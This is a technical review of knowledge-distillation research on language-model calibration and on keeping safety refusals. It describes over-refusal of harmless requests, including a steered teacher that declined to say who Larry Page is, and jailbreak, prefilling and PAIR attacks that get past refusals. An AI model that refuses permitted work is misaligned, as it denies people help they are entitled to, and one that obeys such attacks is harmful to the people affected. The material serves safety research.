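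Better evidence that hints themselves reduce doubt comes from Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model 100 maths problems and counted how often it used ten words that tend to mark doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". It used these words an average of 182.5 times per answer without a hint and 8.8 times when it saw the full solution. Its answers were also much shorter with the solution, but the count per thousand tokens still fell from about 14 to 5.

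Kim and colleagues then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on answers written with the solution in view reduced its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 54.8% to 20.2%, while training on answers written without a hint reduced it only to 51.0%. Words of doubt seem to accompany useful work, such as checking a step or trying another approach, and a student trained on the hinted answers stops doing this work. SDPO with full solutions also lowered this model's AIME score, by about 40%. These experiments measured accuracy and wording, so they don't show what happened to calibration.

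### Replacing the teacher's confidence

Zhang and colleagues propose a repair called calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD). It keeps the teacher's guidance on reasoning and replaces its confidence with the student's measured success rate:

1. The student attempts the question several times, usually eight, without a hint.
2. An automatic check marks each attempt. If three of eight are right, the success rate is 0.375.
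3. The algorithm takes another answer from the student and replaces its stated confidence with 0.375.
4. It makes the same replacement in the teacher's hint.
5. Training continues as before, with the reverse KL divergence on the revised text.

The success rate is an unbiased estimate of $\mu(x)$, the student's chance of success, and is updated as the student improves. With four attempts or fewer, the models stayed overconfident, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to targets that are too coarse: a single attempt gives only 0 or 1, while eight give nine possible values. SDPO already generates these attempts, so CaOPD adds little computation to it, but SDFT needs eight extra attempts per question.

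| ECE | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.486 | 0.266 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.321 | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.314 | 0.180 |

For Qwen3-8B on tool use with SDFT, the ranking score rose from 0.085 to 0.555. In one example, the task was to retrieve a Bible verse, and both the SDFT and CaOPD models added inputs that nobody had asked for. The SDFT model stated a confidence of 1.00 in its wrong answer, and the CaOPD model stated 0.10. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose in every comparison. RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that penalises misplaced confidence, had almost the same ECE as CaOPD for Qwen3-8B on science, at 0.143, but its accuracy was only 65.8%, compared with 80.3% for CaOPD.

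CaOPD doesn't make confidence accurate, however. On tool use with SDFT, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence was within a point of its accuracy, but its ECE was still 0.228, because the model was too confident in some answers and not confident enough in others, and these errors cancelled in the average. CaOPD can also overcorrect. Qwen3-8B was 11.8 points underconfident on science, and Olmo-3-7B was about 25 points underconfident on tool use after training on both tasks. Qwen3-0.6B had a confidence of roughly 30% and an accuracy of about 58%. One possible cause of this underconfidence is that the attempts used a sampling temperature of 1.0, while the tests used 0.6, and models often make fewer mistakes at the lower temperature.

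CaOPD gives every answer to a question the same confidence target. If six of eight attempts are right, the student learns to state 0.75 after both right and wrong answers. *CALIBER* (2026) separates these cases by asking for confidence twice. The model learns to predict its success rate on the question before it reasons, and whether its particular answer is right afterwards. Swapping the two targets harmed calibration, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question.

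There seems to be no independent replication of *The Illusion of Certainty*, nor a published reply to it. The closest independent test of the repair is by Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, who trained Qwen3-14B on its own answers to trivia questions after replacing the confidence it had stated. They tested it on three other sets of factual questions:

| Confidence in the training text | ECE on other question sets |
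|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.542 |
| Left as the model stated it | 0.522 |
| Replaced by measured success rate | 0.227 |
| Replaced by estimate from internal activations, per answer | 0.113 |
| Replaced by the same estimate, averaged per question | 0.099 |

Replacing confidence with the success rate also worked here, although the student learned from written text instead of a teacher's soft outputs. A simple classifier produced the estimates from the model's internal activations just before it gave its answer. These estimates were less accurate than the measured success rate on the training questions, but the student learned better from them. Xi and colleagues suggest that the success rate varies partly for reasons the model can't detect in itself, so it can only memorise that part of the variation. Averaging the estimates for each question helped further, which makes CaOPD's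 use of one target per question look less harmful than the *CALIBER* result implies.

Xi and colleagues also tried rescaling the stated confidence after training, a method that takes less compute and that Zhang and colleagues left out. This reduced ECE from 0.178 to 0.013 on questions like those used to fit the scale. On the other sets, it reduced ECE only to 0.274. If a model will answer only familiar kinds of question, rescaling may be enough.

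### Peers with the same or different information

The argument in *The Illusion of Certainty* requires a teacher with information that the student won't have when the student is used. Peers meet this condition if they are given different information, such as a document or feedback that only one of them receives. Each could then learn confidence that only the other's information justifies. If both peers are given only the question, neither has extra information, so the paper's propositions don't apply.

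A teacher's confidence can be a suitable target even when the teacher has more information than the student. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to predict, before solving a problem, how confident it would be afterwards. This improved calibration within a domain, but not consistently when the dataset changed. The later estimate is better informed but still concerns the model's own unaided answer. If it is well calibrated, its average over many attempts is the model's real success rate, which is the right target for the earlier estimate. By contrast, a teacher that has read the solution is rating an answer it had help with, rather than the model's unaided answer.

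Peers with the same information can still be poorly calibrated. When Xi and colleagues left the stated confidence unchanged in the training text, the model remained almost as overconfident as before, and two overconfident peers could likewise reinforce each other's overconfidence. Training on confidently worded answers can also hurt performance, even without a hint. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) trained two models on 800 of their own correct answers, which they had been instructed to write without expressing doubt. Their AIME 2024 scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, drops of two and four problems out of 30.

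A weaker peer that copies a stronger one's confidence will be overconfident, as with image classifiers. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) distilled a stronger teacher into a weaker student that saw the same questions. Both models labelled the reliability of each step in their reasoning. Distillation raised a four-billion-parameter student's score for factual accuracy and helpfulness from 63.2 to 66.1, so a stronger partner can improve what a model chooses to assert. That score doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

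A well-calibrated peer might also be slow to correct an overconfident one. A common form of on-policy distillation compares the two models only on the token that the student wrote. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, show that its push on that token has size

$$|\log p_T - \log p_S|\,(1 - p_S)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token. Suppose the student gives the figure "1.0" a probability of 0.99 and its partner gives it 0.5. The push is then only about 0.007, because the second factor is nearly zero. The loss that Cao and colleagues propose uses the plain difference in probability, which is 0.49. In their main experiment, tokens to which the student gave more than 0.9 made up about 72% of its text but received 2.4% of the total push under the common loss and 46.5% under theirs. Their main results are for maths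 accuracy, and the effect on stated confidence is an inference from the formula.

CaOPD could in principle be used with peers, since it needs only a student's attempts and a way to check them. Each peer would have to learn from its own success rate, because its partner's rate would be wrong for it whenever the two differ in ability or information.

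## Refusals copied from another model's answers

A developer can try to teach a model to refuse by sending harmful prompts to a safer model, saving its answers, and training the first model on them. Most safety training uses English, and a model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in a language such as Bengali. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to close that gap by using this method in ten languages in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). Two of the three models they trained became clearly less safe.

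### Copying o1-mini's refusals

The teacher was o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues gave it 28,190 prompts from XSafety, a collection of unsafe requests, and saved its answers. They then fine-tuned three smaller models on the prompts and answers using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In this case, the matrices made up about 0.5% of the parameters.

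The students trained on o1-mini's text rather than its soft outputs, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's token probabilities. If o1-mini would refuse a prompt nine times in ten and discuss it the tenth time, the student trained on a single answer, which could be either a refusal or a discussion.

The test was MultiJail, a separate set of 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, marked each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant). The table gives the share of unsafe answers before and after training. It includes English only in the overall figure.

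| Model | All ten languages | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% → 13.9% | 8.6% → 9.2% | 10.2% → 13.8% | 20.2% → 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% → 21.6% | 2.9% → 16.9% | 5.6% → 24.2% | 7.2% → 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% → 8.3% | 2.7% → 4.4% | 6.1% → 7.9% | 8.0% → 14.1% |

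These figures come from one training run per model. Over five runs, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, both far outside what chance would produce. Llama's rise was not significant, and three of its four runs ended slightly below the original 12.5%. The share of safe answers in those three runs still fell from 77% to about 71%, because more answers were invalid.

The change in Llama's unsafe share varied between languages within the groups. The share fell by two or three points in Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese, so given the group averages in the table, it must have risen by roughly six points in Vietnamese and Bengali. Bengali was in the training data, but Swahili and Javanese were not. Each fall amounts to only five to ten prompts, so the falls could be due to chance.

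About 70% of Qwen's additional unsafe answers were in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Training reduced that share by about ten points, and the unsafe share rose by about the same amount. Part of Qwen's apparent loss of safety is therefore a gain in fluency, since a model can only give a harmful answer in Swahili if it can write the language intelligibly.

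Larger students also became less safe. The share of unsafe answers rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights instead of using LoRA also raised its unsafe share, to 19.8%, so LoRA wasn't the cause.

### Borderline answers

Zhang and colleagues had another model sort o1-mini's answers. It labelled 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject at length while staying technically safe. The remaining 9.7% fitted neither description.

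A student model that copies a teacher's boundary answers can produce worse ones. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini wrote that his atrocities far outweighed any supposed benefits. After training on o1-mini's answers, Gemma also began by condemning him, but then said that some of his ideas had resonated with Germans and listed them. It had learned to write a balanced discussion without learning where the teacher would stop.

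Zhang and colleagues then trained new copies of the students on the simple refusals alone. They also tested mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Measure | Model | Original | All answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Unsafe answers | Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe answers | Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
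| Maths accuracy | Llama-3-8B | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Maths accuracy | Gemma-2-2B | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Maths accuracy | Qwen3-8B | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Llama and Qwen became safer than they had originally been, while Gemma was still more than twice as likely to give an unsafe answer than it had originally been. The boundary answers may not be the only cause of the unsafe behaviour, because the new training set also left out the 9.7% of answers that fitted neither description, including any in which o1-mini had complied with the harmful request.

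The smaller training set also meant less training, but this probably made little difference, since Zhang and colleagues saw similar rises in unsafe answers across one to five epochs. They did not report over-refusal. The maths scores show that the students still answered ordinary questions, but they might have begun to decline harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

### The teacher's answers or fine-tuning itself

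Zhang and colleagues propose that three causes combined: the boundary answers, the amplification of o1-mini's own weaknesses, and catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier abilities. They consider forgetting the most important and cite the maths scores as evidence. But training with simple refusals lowered Llama's maths accuracy about as much as training with all the answers, and led to less than half the share of unsafe answers. Llama and Gemma also lost almost the same amount of accuracy in maths, but only Gemma became much less safe. General forgetting therefore doesn't explain which students lost their refusals.

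*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) provides some independent support for amplification. It finds that distillation transfers a teacher's errors disproportionately, and more so when training relies more heavily on the teacher. A direct test would be to check whether Zhang and colleagues' students failed on the same requests as o1-mini, but they don't report this.

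A simpler explanation is that any fine-tuning weakens refusals, whoever wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless, human-written data had this effect. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to train the same students on an equal amount of harmless text not written by o1-mini. In the results with simple refusals, two models became safer after fine-tuning, which rules out only the claim that fine-tuning always weakens refusals.

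Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, provide a similar comparison for other models. They trained students with two to three billion parameters on about 11,000 harmless instructions and answers. One group learned only from the text. The other group also matched the soft outputs of a larger model from the same family, with equal weight on the text and on the forward KL divergence. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two standard tests:

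| Student and test | Original | Text only | Text and soft outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning on harmless text without a teacher weakened refusals in all six comparisons, and in three it did slightly more damage than distillation. This strongly supports the simpler explanation that fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. Gemma-2-2B, also the worst affected of Zhang's students, lost over 40% of its refusals on SORRY-Bench without seeing a harmful prompt or a teacher's answer. The results with simple refusals show that the content of o1-mini's answers still mattered, but it added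 to the loss that fine-tuning can cause.

### Soft outputs compared with text

According to Zhang and colleagues, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, shows that matching logits weakens safety about 50% more than copying text. This result is known only through their citation.

Budathoki's results only partly support that claim. Adding soft outputs made Llama much less safe on HarmBench but barely affected Qwen. The direction of the KL divergence also mattered. With reverse KL, Llama's HarmBench figure was 26.6%, not far above the 22.5% for text alone. Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure was 41.3%, well below the 53.2% for text alone. All these students learned partly from text, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of soft outputs.

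In theory, a safe teacher's soft outputs on harmless text could help preserve a student's refusals. These students lost refusals, but their teachers may not have been very safe. Budathoki and colleagues describe the teachers as fine-tuned, and when they fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter Gemma on the harmless instructions, its SORRY-Bench figure rose from 12.1% to 46.4%. The Gemma student may therefore have copied a teacher that had already lost many of its refusals. This is less likely for Llama, because the fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model reached only 15.7% on HarmBench, while the student reached 39.8%.

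### The format of the prompt

Chat models receive each conversation in a chat template, a fixed format with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Budathoki and colleagues trained the students in the table above with this template. They trained other students on the same instructions in a plain format, with the headings "Instruction" and "Response" instead of special markers.

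Students trained in the plain format kept more of their refusals than those trained in the chat format when both were tested in the chat template. On SORRY-Bench, harmful requests succeeded 19.2% of the time with the plain-format Gemma student and 51.4% with the chat-format one. Qwen's refusals stayed close to the original level on both SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. On HarmBench, the success rate of harmful requests to Llama rose to 29.8% even with plain-format training, but stayed at 12.6% when training used reverse KL. The plain-format students improved less at following instructions.

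But plain-format training mostly moved the loss of safety from the chat template to the plain format. When Budathoki and colleagues put the SORRY-Bench requests in the plain format, harmful requests succeeded much more often with these students than with the original models. The success rate rose from 35.2% to 50.6% for Llama, from 19.9% to 41.0% for Gemma, and from 44.9% to 57.7% for Qwen. A developer who tested only in the chat template would have missed this. Students trained in the chat template became less safe in both formats.

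In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, refusals declined most when the teacher's and student's templates matched. When only one of the two networks used the chat template, regardless of which one, Llama's HarmBench figure stayed between 11.4% and 13.4%, close to the original 12.2%. They conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but their results fit better with an effect of matching templates. Since they don't report how well the students with mismatched templates learned the task, those students may have kept their refusals simply because they learned little.

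They also looked at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a prompt. The average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts gives a "refusal direction". In the plain-format students, this direction was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. In the chat-format students, the similarity was between 0.53 and 0.75. Adding the original direction to the plain-format students' activations reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 15% to 5% for Llama, from 7.5% to zero for Gemma, and from 12.5% to zero for Qwen. They tested this on only 40 harmful prompts and didn't check whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones.

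### Safety lost with reasoning traces

Distillation often teaches small models to reason by having them copy a larger model's written working. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, measured what this does to safety. They trained three small models on GPT-3.5's worked answers to reasoning problems, then gave them 80 harmful requests. They also tested a method of their own, SLowED, which makes two changes to training:

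- It leaves out the half of the words in the teacher's reasoning about which the student is least uncertain.
- It limits how far the weights can move in each epoch. If the weights go from $\Theta_i$ to $\Theta_{i+1}$ and the distance exceeds a limit $\tau$, the method shortens the move to

$$\hat\Theta_{i+1} = \Theta_i + \tau\,\frac{\Theta_{i+1}-\Theta_i}{\|\Theta_{i+1}-\Theta_i\|}$$

| Measure | Student | Original | Standard distillation | SLowED |
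|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.0% | 16.3% | 68.8% |
| Safe answers | Llama-3.2-1B | 47.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Safe answers | BLOOM-1.1B | 71.3% | 45.0% | 66.3% |
| Reasoning accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.9% | 54.6% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B | 4.4% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| Reasoning accuracy | BLOOM-1.1B | 2.3% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Standard distillation made all three students much less safe, although the training text had nothing to do with harmful requests. But these were general pretrained models that no developer had trained to refuse. BLOOM gave the most safe answers before distillation and could answer almost no reasoning questions, so many of its "safe" answers may have been incoherent. As with Qwen in Swahili, some of the apparent loss of safety may be a gain in ability.

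SLowED kept most of the safe answers, and Qwen gained some. Ma and colleagues believe that a model stays safe if its weights remain close to where they started, but their evidence is mixed. Llama gave many more safe answers under SLowED than under standard distillation, although the difference in how far its weights moved was not large (14.4 units compared with 18.1). When Ma and colleagues raised the limit on Qwen's weight changes from 0.1 to 10, safety became less stable but generally improved. Qwen was also less accurate on the kind of problem used in training, scoring 36.0% after SLowED compared with 64.5% after standard distillation.

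### Unsafe answers and the earlier model

Training a student on reasoning traces about safety can also strengthen its refusals. In deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, a reasoning model reads safety policies, reasons about a prompt and answers it. After a filter removes poor examples, the student learns from the reasoning and the answers without seeing the policies. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested the method with seven teachers and six students. In one test, another language model kept rewriting a harmful request to get past the student's refusals. With deliberative alignment, the attacking model's success rate fell from 88% to 68% against a one-billion-parameter Llama model and from 68% to 18% against a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

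Copying text doesn't always weaken refusals. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Pathmanathan and Huang filtered the teacher's answers, included its reasoning and mixed in harmless prompts. Any of these differences could explain their better result. A safer teacher didn't always produce a safer student, and Lee and Chung found the same for robust image classifiers.

The students still gave some unsafe answers, but not consistently. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. To see where the unsafe answers came from, they compared each distilled student with a copy saved before distillation. For a prompt and answer with $L$ tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_L$, they calculated

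$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{after}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\,\|\,p_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big)$$

where $p_{\text{after}}$ and $p_{\text{before}}$ are the probabilities from the distilled student and the earlier copy. The divergence tended to be lower for unsafe answers, so on those answers the student was behaving more like its earlier self. The two models' activations at the end of the answer separated safe from unsafe answers more clearly.

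Pathmanathan and Huang used this to pick whichever of the eight answers had activations least like the earlier model's. On three tests, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% of its previous value. It also reduced scores on two tests of general ability by 8% and 11%.

This is good evidence that unsafe answers are correlated with the model's old behaviour, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other. Distillation taught the students to reason about safety before refusing, so a safe answer would differ from the earlier model's either way. The same selection method made almost no difference to models trained with ordinary instruction tuning. Zhang's students, which copied answers without reasoning, might not show the pattern either.

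### Refusals between peers

None of these experiments used peers, but two peers that exchange soft outputs only on harmless text would be in a similar position to Budathoki's students. Both could lose refusals even if they started out safe, and neither would remain a stable source of refusals for the other.

Adding harmful prompts to the exchange should help if both peers refuse them clearly. If one peer refuses and the other complies, the mutual learning loss makes their answers more alike, so the safer peer moves towards complying. If a peer discusses a harmful subject carefully, as o1-mini often did, its partner could also learn to discuss it carelessly.

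The exchange would need to cover the languages and prompt formats that people will use, because students in these experiments often refused in one setting and complied in another. Agreement between peers is also a poor check on safety if both started from the same model, because they share the habits they had before training and could both revert to the same unsafe answer. Comparing each peer with a copy saved before training might reveal this, at least for peers that learn to reason about safety.

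## Refusals taught by a model to itself

Students that copied another model's saved refusals often became less safe. A model can also learn to refuse from its own answers, scored by a copy of itself that is given safety instructions. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this method OPSA. Many models will refuse a harmful request when told to, even if they usually comply, so the training only has to make refusal the default.

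### One harmful prompt, step by step

The student and the teacher start as the same model. The teacher's weights stay frozen, and it reads an instruction that the student never sees. For a harmful request, the instruction includes the words "Your only allowed action is to refuse". For a harmless one, it tells the teacher to answer fully and not to refuse. Suppose someone asks for help breaking into a neighbour's house:

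1. The student reads only the request and begins its answer with "Sure".
2. The teacher reads the instruction, the request and the student's answer, and scores each token.
3. At the first position, the student gave "Sure" a probability of 0.70, "I" (as in "I can't help") 0.20 and everything else 0.10. The teacher gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05.
4. OPSA averages the forward KL divergence, here 1.19, and the reverse, here 1.62, so the loss at this position is 1.40.
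5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which makes "I" a more likely first word.
6. When a similar request comes up, the student writes a new answer and the teacher scores that one.

After training, the student should refuse without the instruction.

The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. Fu and colleagues collected 30 versions and measured each one's "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which it changes the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. They then trained students with a weak, a medium and a strong instruction, using only 96 harmful prompts. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the results were:

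| Flip rate of the instruction | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmless WildBenign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| 71% | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| 78% | 5.1% | 23.5% |

A safer teacher produced a safer student, as it did for the other two models tested. With the strongest instruction, Qwen3-1.7B's refusals of harmless WildBenign prompts also rose from zero to 19.0%. These figures from Fu and colleagues contradict their statement that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly.

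### What the safety score combines

The main experiments compared OPSA with two other methods on five reasoning models, using prompts from the same collection of 40,000. In SafeChain, the student copies answers written by an outside teacher with 70 billion parameters. In ThinkSafe, the student writes its own answers before training, under an instruction to refuse harmful requests. A filter removes the unsafe answers, and the student then learns to copy the rest.

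The safety score is one minus the average of five rates:

$$S = 1 - \tfrac{1}{5}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + r_1 + r_2)$$

$h_1$ to $h_3$ are the shares of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully on three tests, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of harmless prompts that it refused on two other tests. The table gives the score as a percentage. The R1-Distill models are smaller models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

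| Model | Original | Outside teacher | Own fixed text | OPSA | OPSA's gain over own fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.78 | 71.00 | 82.69 | 88.18 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.42 | 75.18 | 89.85 | 92.90 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.28 | 79.29 | 96.08 | 96.38 | 0.30 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.76 | 68.34 | 69.23 | 78.08 | 8.85 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 66.98 | 78.90 | 90.80 | 93.12 | 2.32 |

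OPSA's two largest gains over the student's own fixed text were 8.85 and 5.49 points. Compared with the outside teacher, it gained 9.74 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 17.18 on Qwen3-0.6B.

A higher score can come from fewer harmful answers or from fewer refusals of harmless prompts. About 3.3 of the 5.49 points came from harmless prompts, mainly because ThinkSafe's student refused 24.4% of the WildBenign prompts and OPSA's refused 7.6%. About 5.8 of the 8.85 points came from harmful requests. On Qwen3-8B, OPSA's student gave slightly more harmful answers than ThinkSafe's on all three tests. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average rate of harmful answers was 3.9% with OPSA and 13.8% with ThinkSafe, but OPSA's student refused 20.8% of the WildBenign prompts, compared with 7.6% for ThinkSafe's. The original model refused none of them.

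Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to training on the student's current answers instead of fixed ones. But OPSA also matches the teacher's soft outputs, while ThinkSafe trains only on text. OPSA's teacher is also told not to refuse harmless prompts, while ThinkSafe's harmless answers were written without any instruction. Either difference could account for some of the gain, and no experiment separates their effects.

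OPSA's students also scored an average of three points higher than ThinkSafe's on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The direction of the KL divergence affected how readily the student refused. Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers 11.8% of the time when trained with forward KL alone, compared with 15.4% when trained with the average of forward and reverse KL, but its over-refusal rate was higher, at 10.3% compared with 6.4%.

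The instruction also shows the teacher whether a request is harmful, which the student has to determine on its own. Hints about the answer can make a student overconfident, and this information might similarly make it too quick to refuse.

### The first few tokens

Fu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the teacher and the original model assigned to tokens at each position in 500 of the original model's answers to harmful prompts. The divergence was highest in the first ten tokens and had faded after about thirty. It was especially large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks that begin a title.

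OPSA's loss gives these tokens no special weight, but they produce the largest updates because the two models differ most on them. They also affect the rest of the answer, since one that begins with "Here are the steps" is likely to go on to give them. After training, OPSA's student had moved closer to the teacher on these tokens than ThinkSafe's had. This is partly to be expected, because OPSA trains the student to reduce its divergence from the teacher and ThinkSafe doesn't.

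Prefilling attacks give more independent evidence. The attacker starts the model's reasoning with a sentence about providing clear instructions, so the model has to change course to refuse. The attack never succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B trained with OPSA. Against R1-Distill-1.5B, it succeeded 3.6% of the time after training with OPSA and 14.3% after training with ThinkSafe.

Fu and colleagues describe this and three other attacks as adaptive, but only one, PAIR, adjusts to the trained model. In PAIR, a second language model reads the target's answers and keeps rewriting the request. OPSA did better than ThinkSafe against it on two models and worse on three:

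| Model | Original | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.5% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 48.8% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 44.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

The attacking model had only seven billion parameters and was limited to three rounds of rewriting, so a stronger attacker would probably succeed more often. Unlike PGD attacks on images, none of the four attacks used the trained model's gradients.

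Average success rates can also hide weaknesses. Fu and colleagues combined each harmful request with 113 human-written jailbreak prompts and tried each combination three times. Only 0.7% of attempts worked on OPSA's Qwen3-8B, but at least one attempt worked for 61.6% of the requests.

### A teacher that refuses almost everything

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) found that students rarely refused harmless requests even when their teacher refused almost all of them. They made the teacher by adding the model's refusal direction to its activations at every token. Versions of this teacher refused between 96% and 100% of 805 harmless instructions. One declined to say who Larry Page is, and another warned that cleaning a showerhead was unsafe. The students refused between 1.2% and 4.0% of the same instructions.

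Training proceeds as follows:

1. The teacher writes refusals to 160 harmless instructions.
2. At each of the first five to seven positions, the algorithm finds the 200 tokens whose probability rose most, in relative terms, when the refusal direction was added. Each of these tokens gets a vote.
3. The 50 tokens with the most votes form a list $V_{\text{safe}}$, with words such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful".
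4. The student answers 100 harmful prompts, eight times each.
5. At each position in these answers, training compares the student's probabilities $p_S$ with the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ only for tokens on the list:

$$L = \sum_{v \in V_{\text{safe}}} p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

This sum includes only the reverse KL divergence's terms for the listed tokens. The full divergence is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, but each term in the partial sum is lowest when $\log(p_S/p_T) + 1 = 0$, which means the student gives the token about 37% of the teacher's probability.

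The teacher's refusals of harmless instructions help to choose the tokens but aren't used in the loss. The student's responses to harmless instructions change only as a side effect of training on harmful ones, and the original model could already tell most harmful instructions from harmless ones. Li and colleagues credit the token list for keeping the change local, but they didn't measure over-refusal without it. When they applied the loss to all tokens, the average score on a maths and a programming test fell from 44.9 to 41.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and by less than a point for the two Qwen models. Training only on harmful prompts may therefore have prevented more over-refusal than the token list did.

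The choice of tokens can still greatly weaken refusals. When the original model wrote the text used to choose them, the token list for Llama-3-8B filled up with line breaks. The trained student then answered 75% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 1%.

The students also differed in how much refusal they learned. Across seven tests, harmful answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B learned so little refusal that it had little chance to over-refuse, so Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence about over-refusal. Its refusals of harmless instructions rose only from 1.4% to 2.7%.

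Those instructions were ordinary requests, which are an easy test of over-refusal. The seven safety tests used fixed sets of harmful requests, and Li and colleagues do not report testing the trained models against attacks.

### When the student has already begun to comply

In on-policy distillation, the teacher evaluates whatever the student writes, including the beginning of a harmful answer. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a teacher with a safety instruction handles such beginnings. The student writes the first part of an answer to a harmful request, the teacher finishes it, and a judge marks the whole answer as safe or unsafe. The "teacher rescue rate" is the share of answers marked safe.

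The share of answers the teacher rescued fell steeply as the student's part grew longer. Before training, it was below three quarters once the student had written 256 tokens. A language model predicts text that fits what came before, so a long compliant beginning can outweigh the instruction. The teacher's probabilities then favour continuing the harmful answer, and the student learns from them. Part of the fall may come from the measure, because the judge also scores what the student wrote. If the student's text is already harmful, the teacher can't make the answer safe by stopping.

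To see what this costs, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on answers cut off at different lengths and measured how often it responded safely to harmful requests:

| Tokens of each answer used in training | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% |
| Up to 32 | 80.3% |
| Up to 128 | 84.2% |
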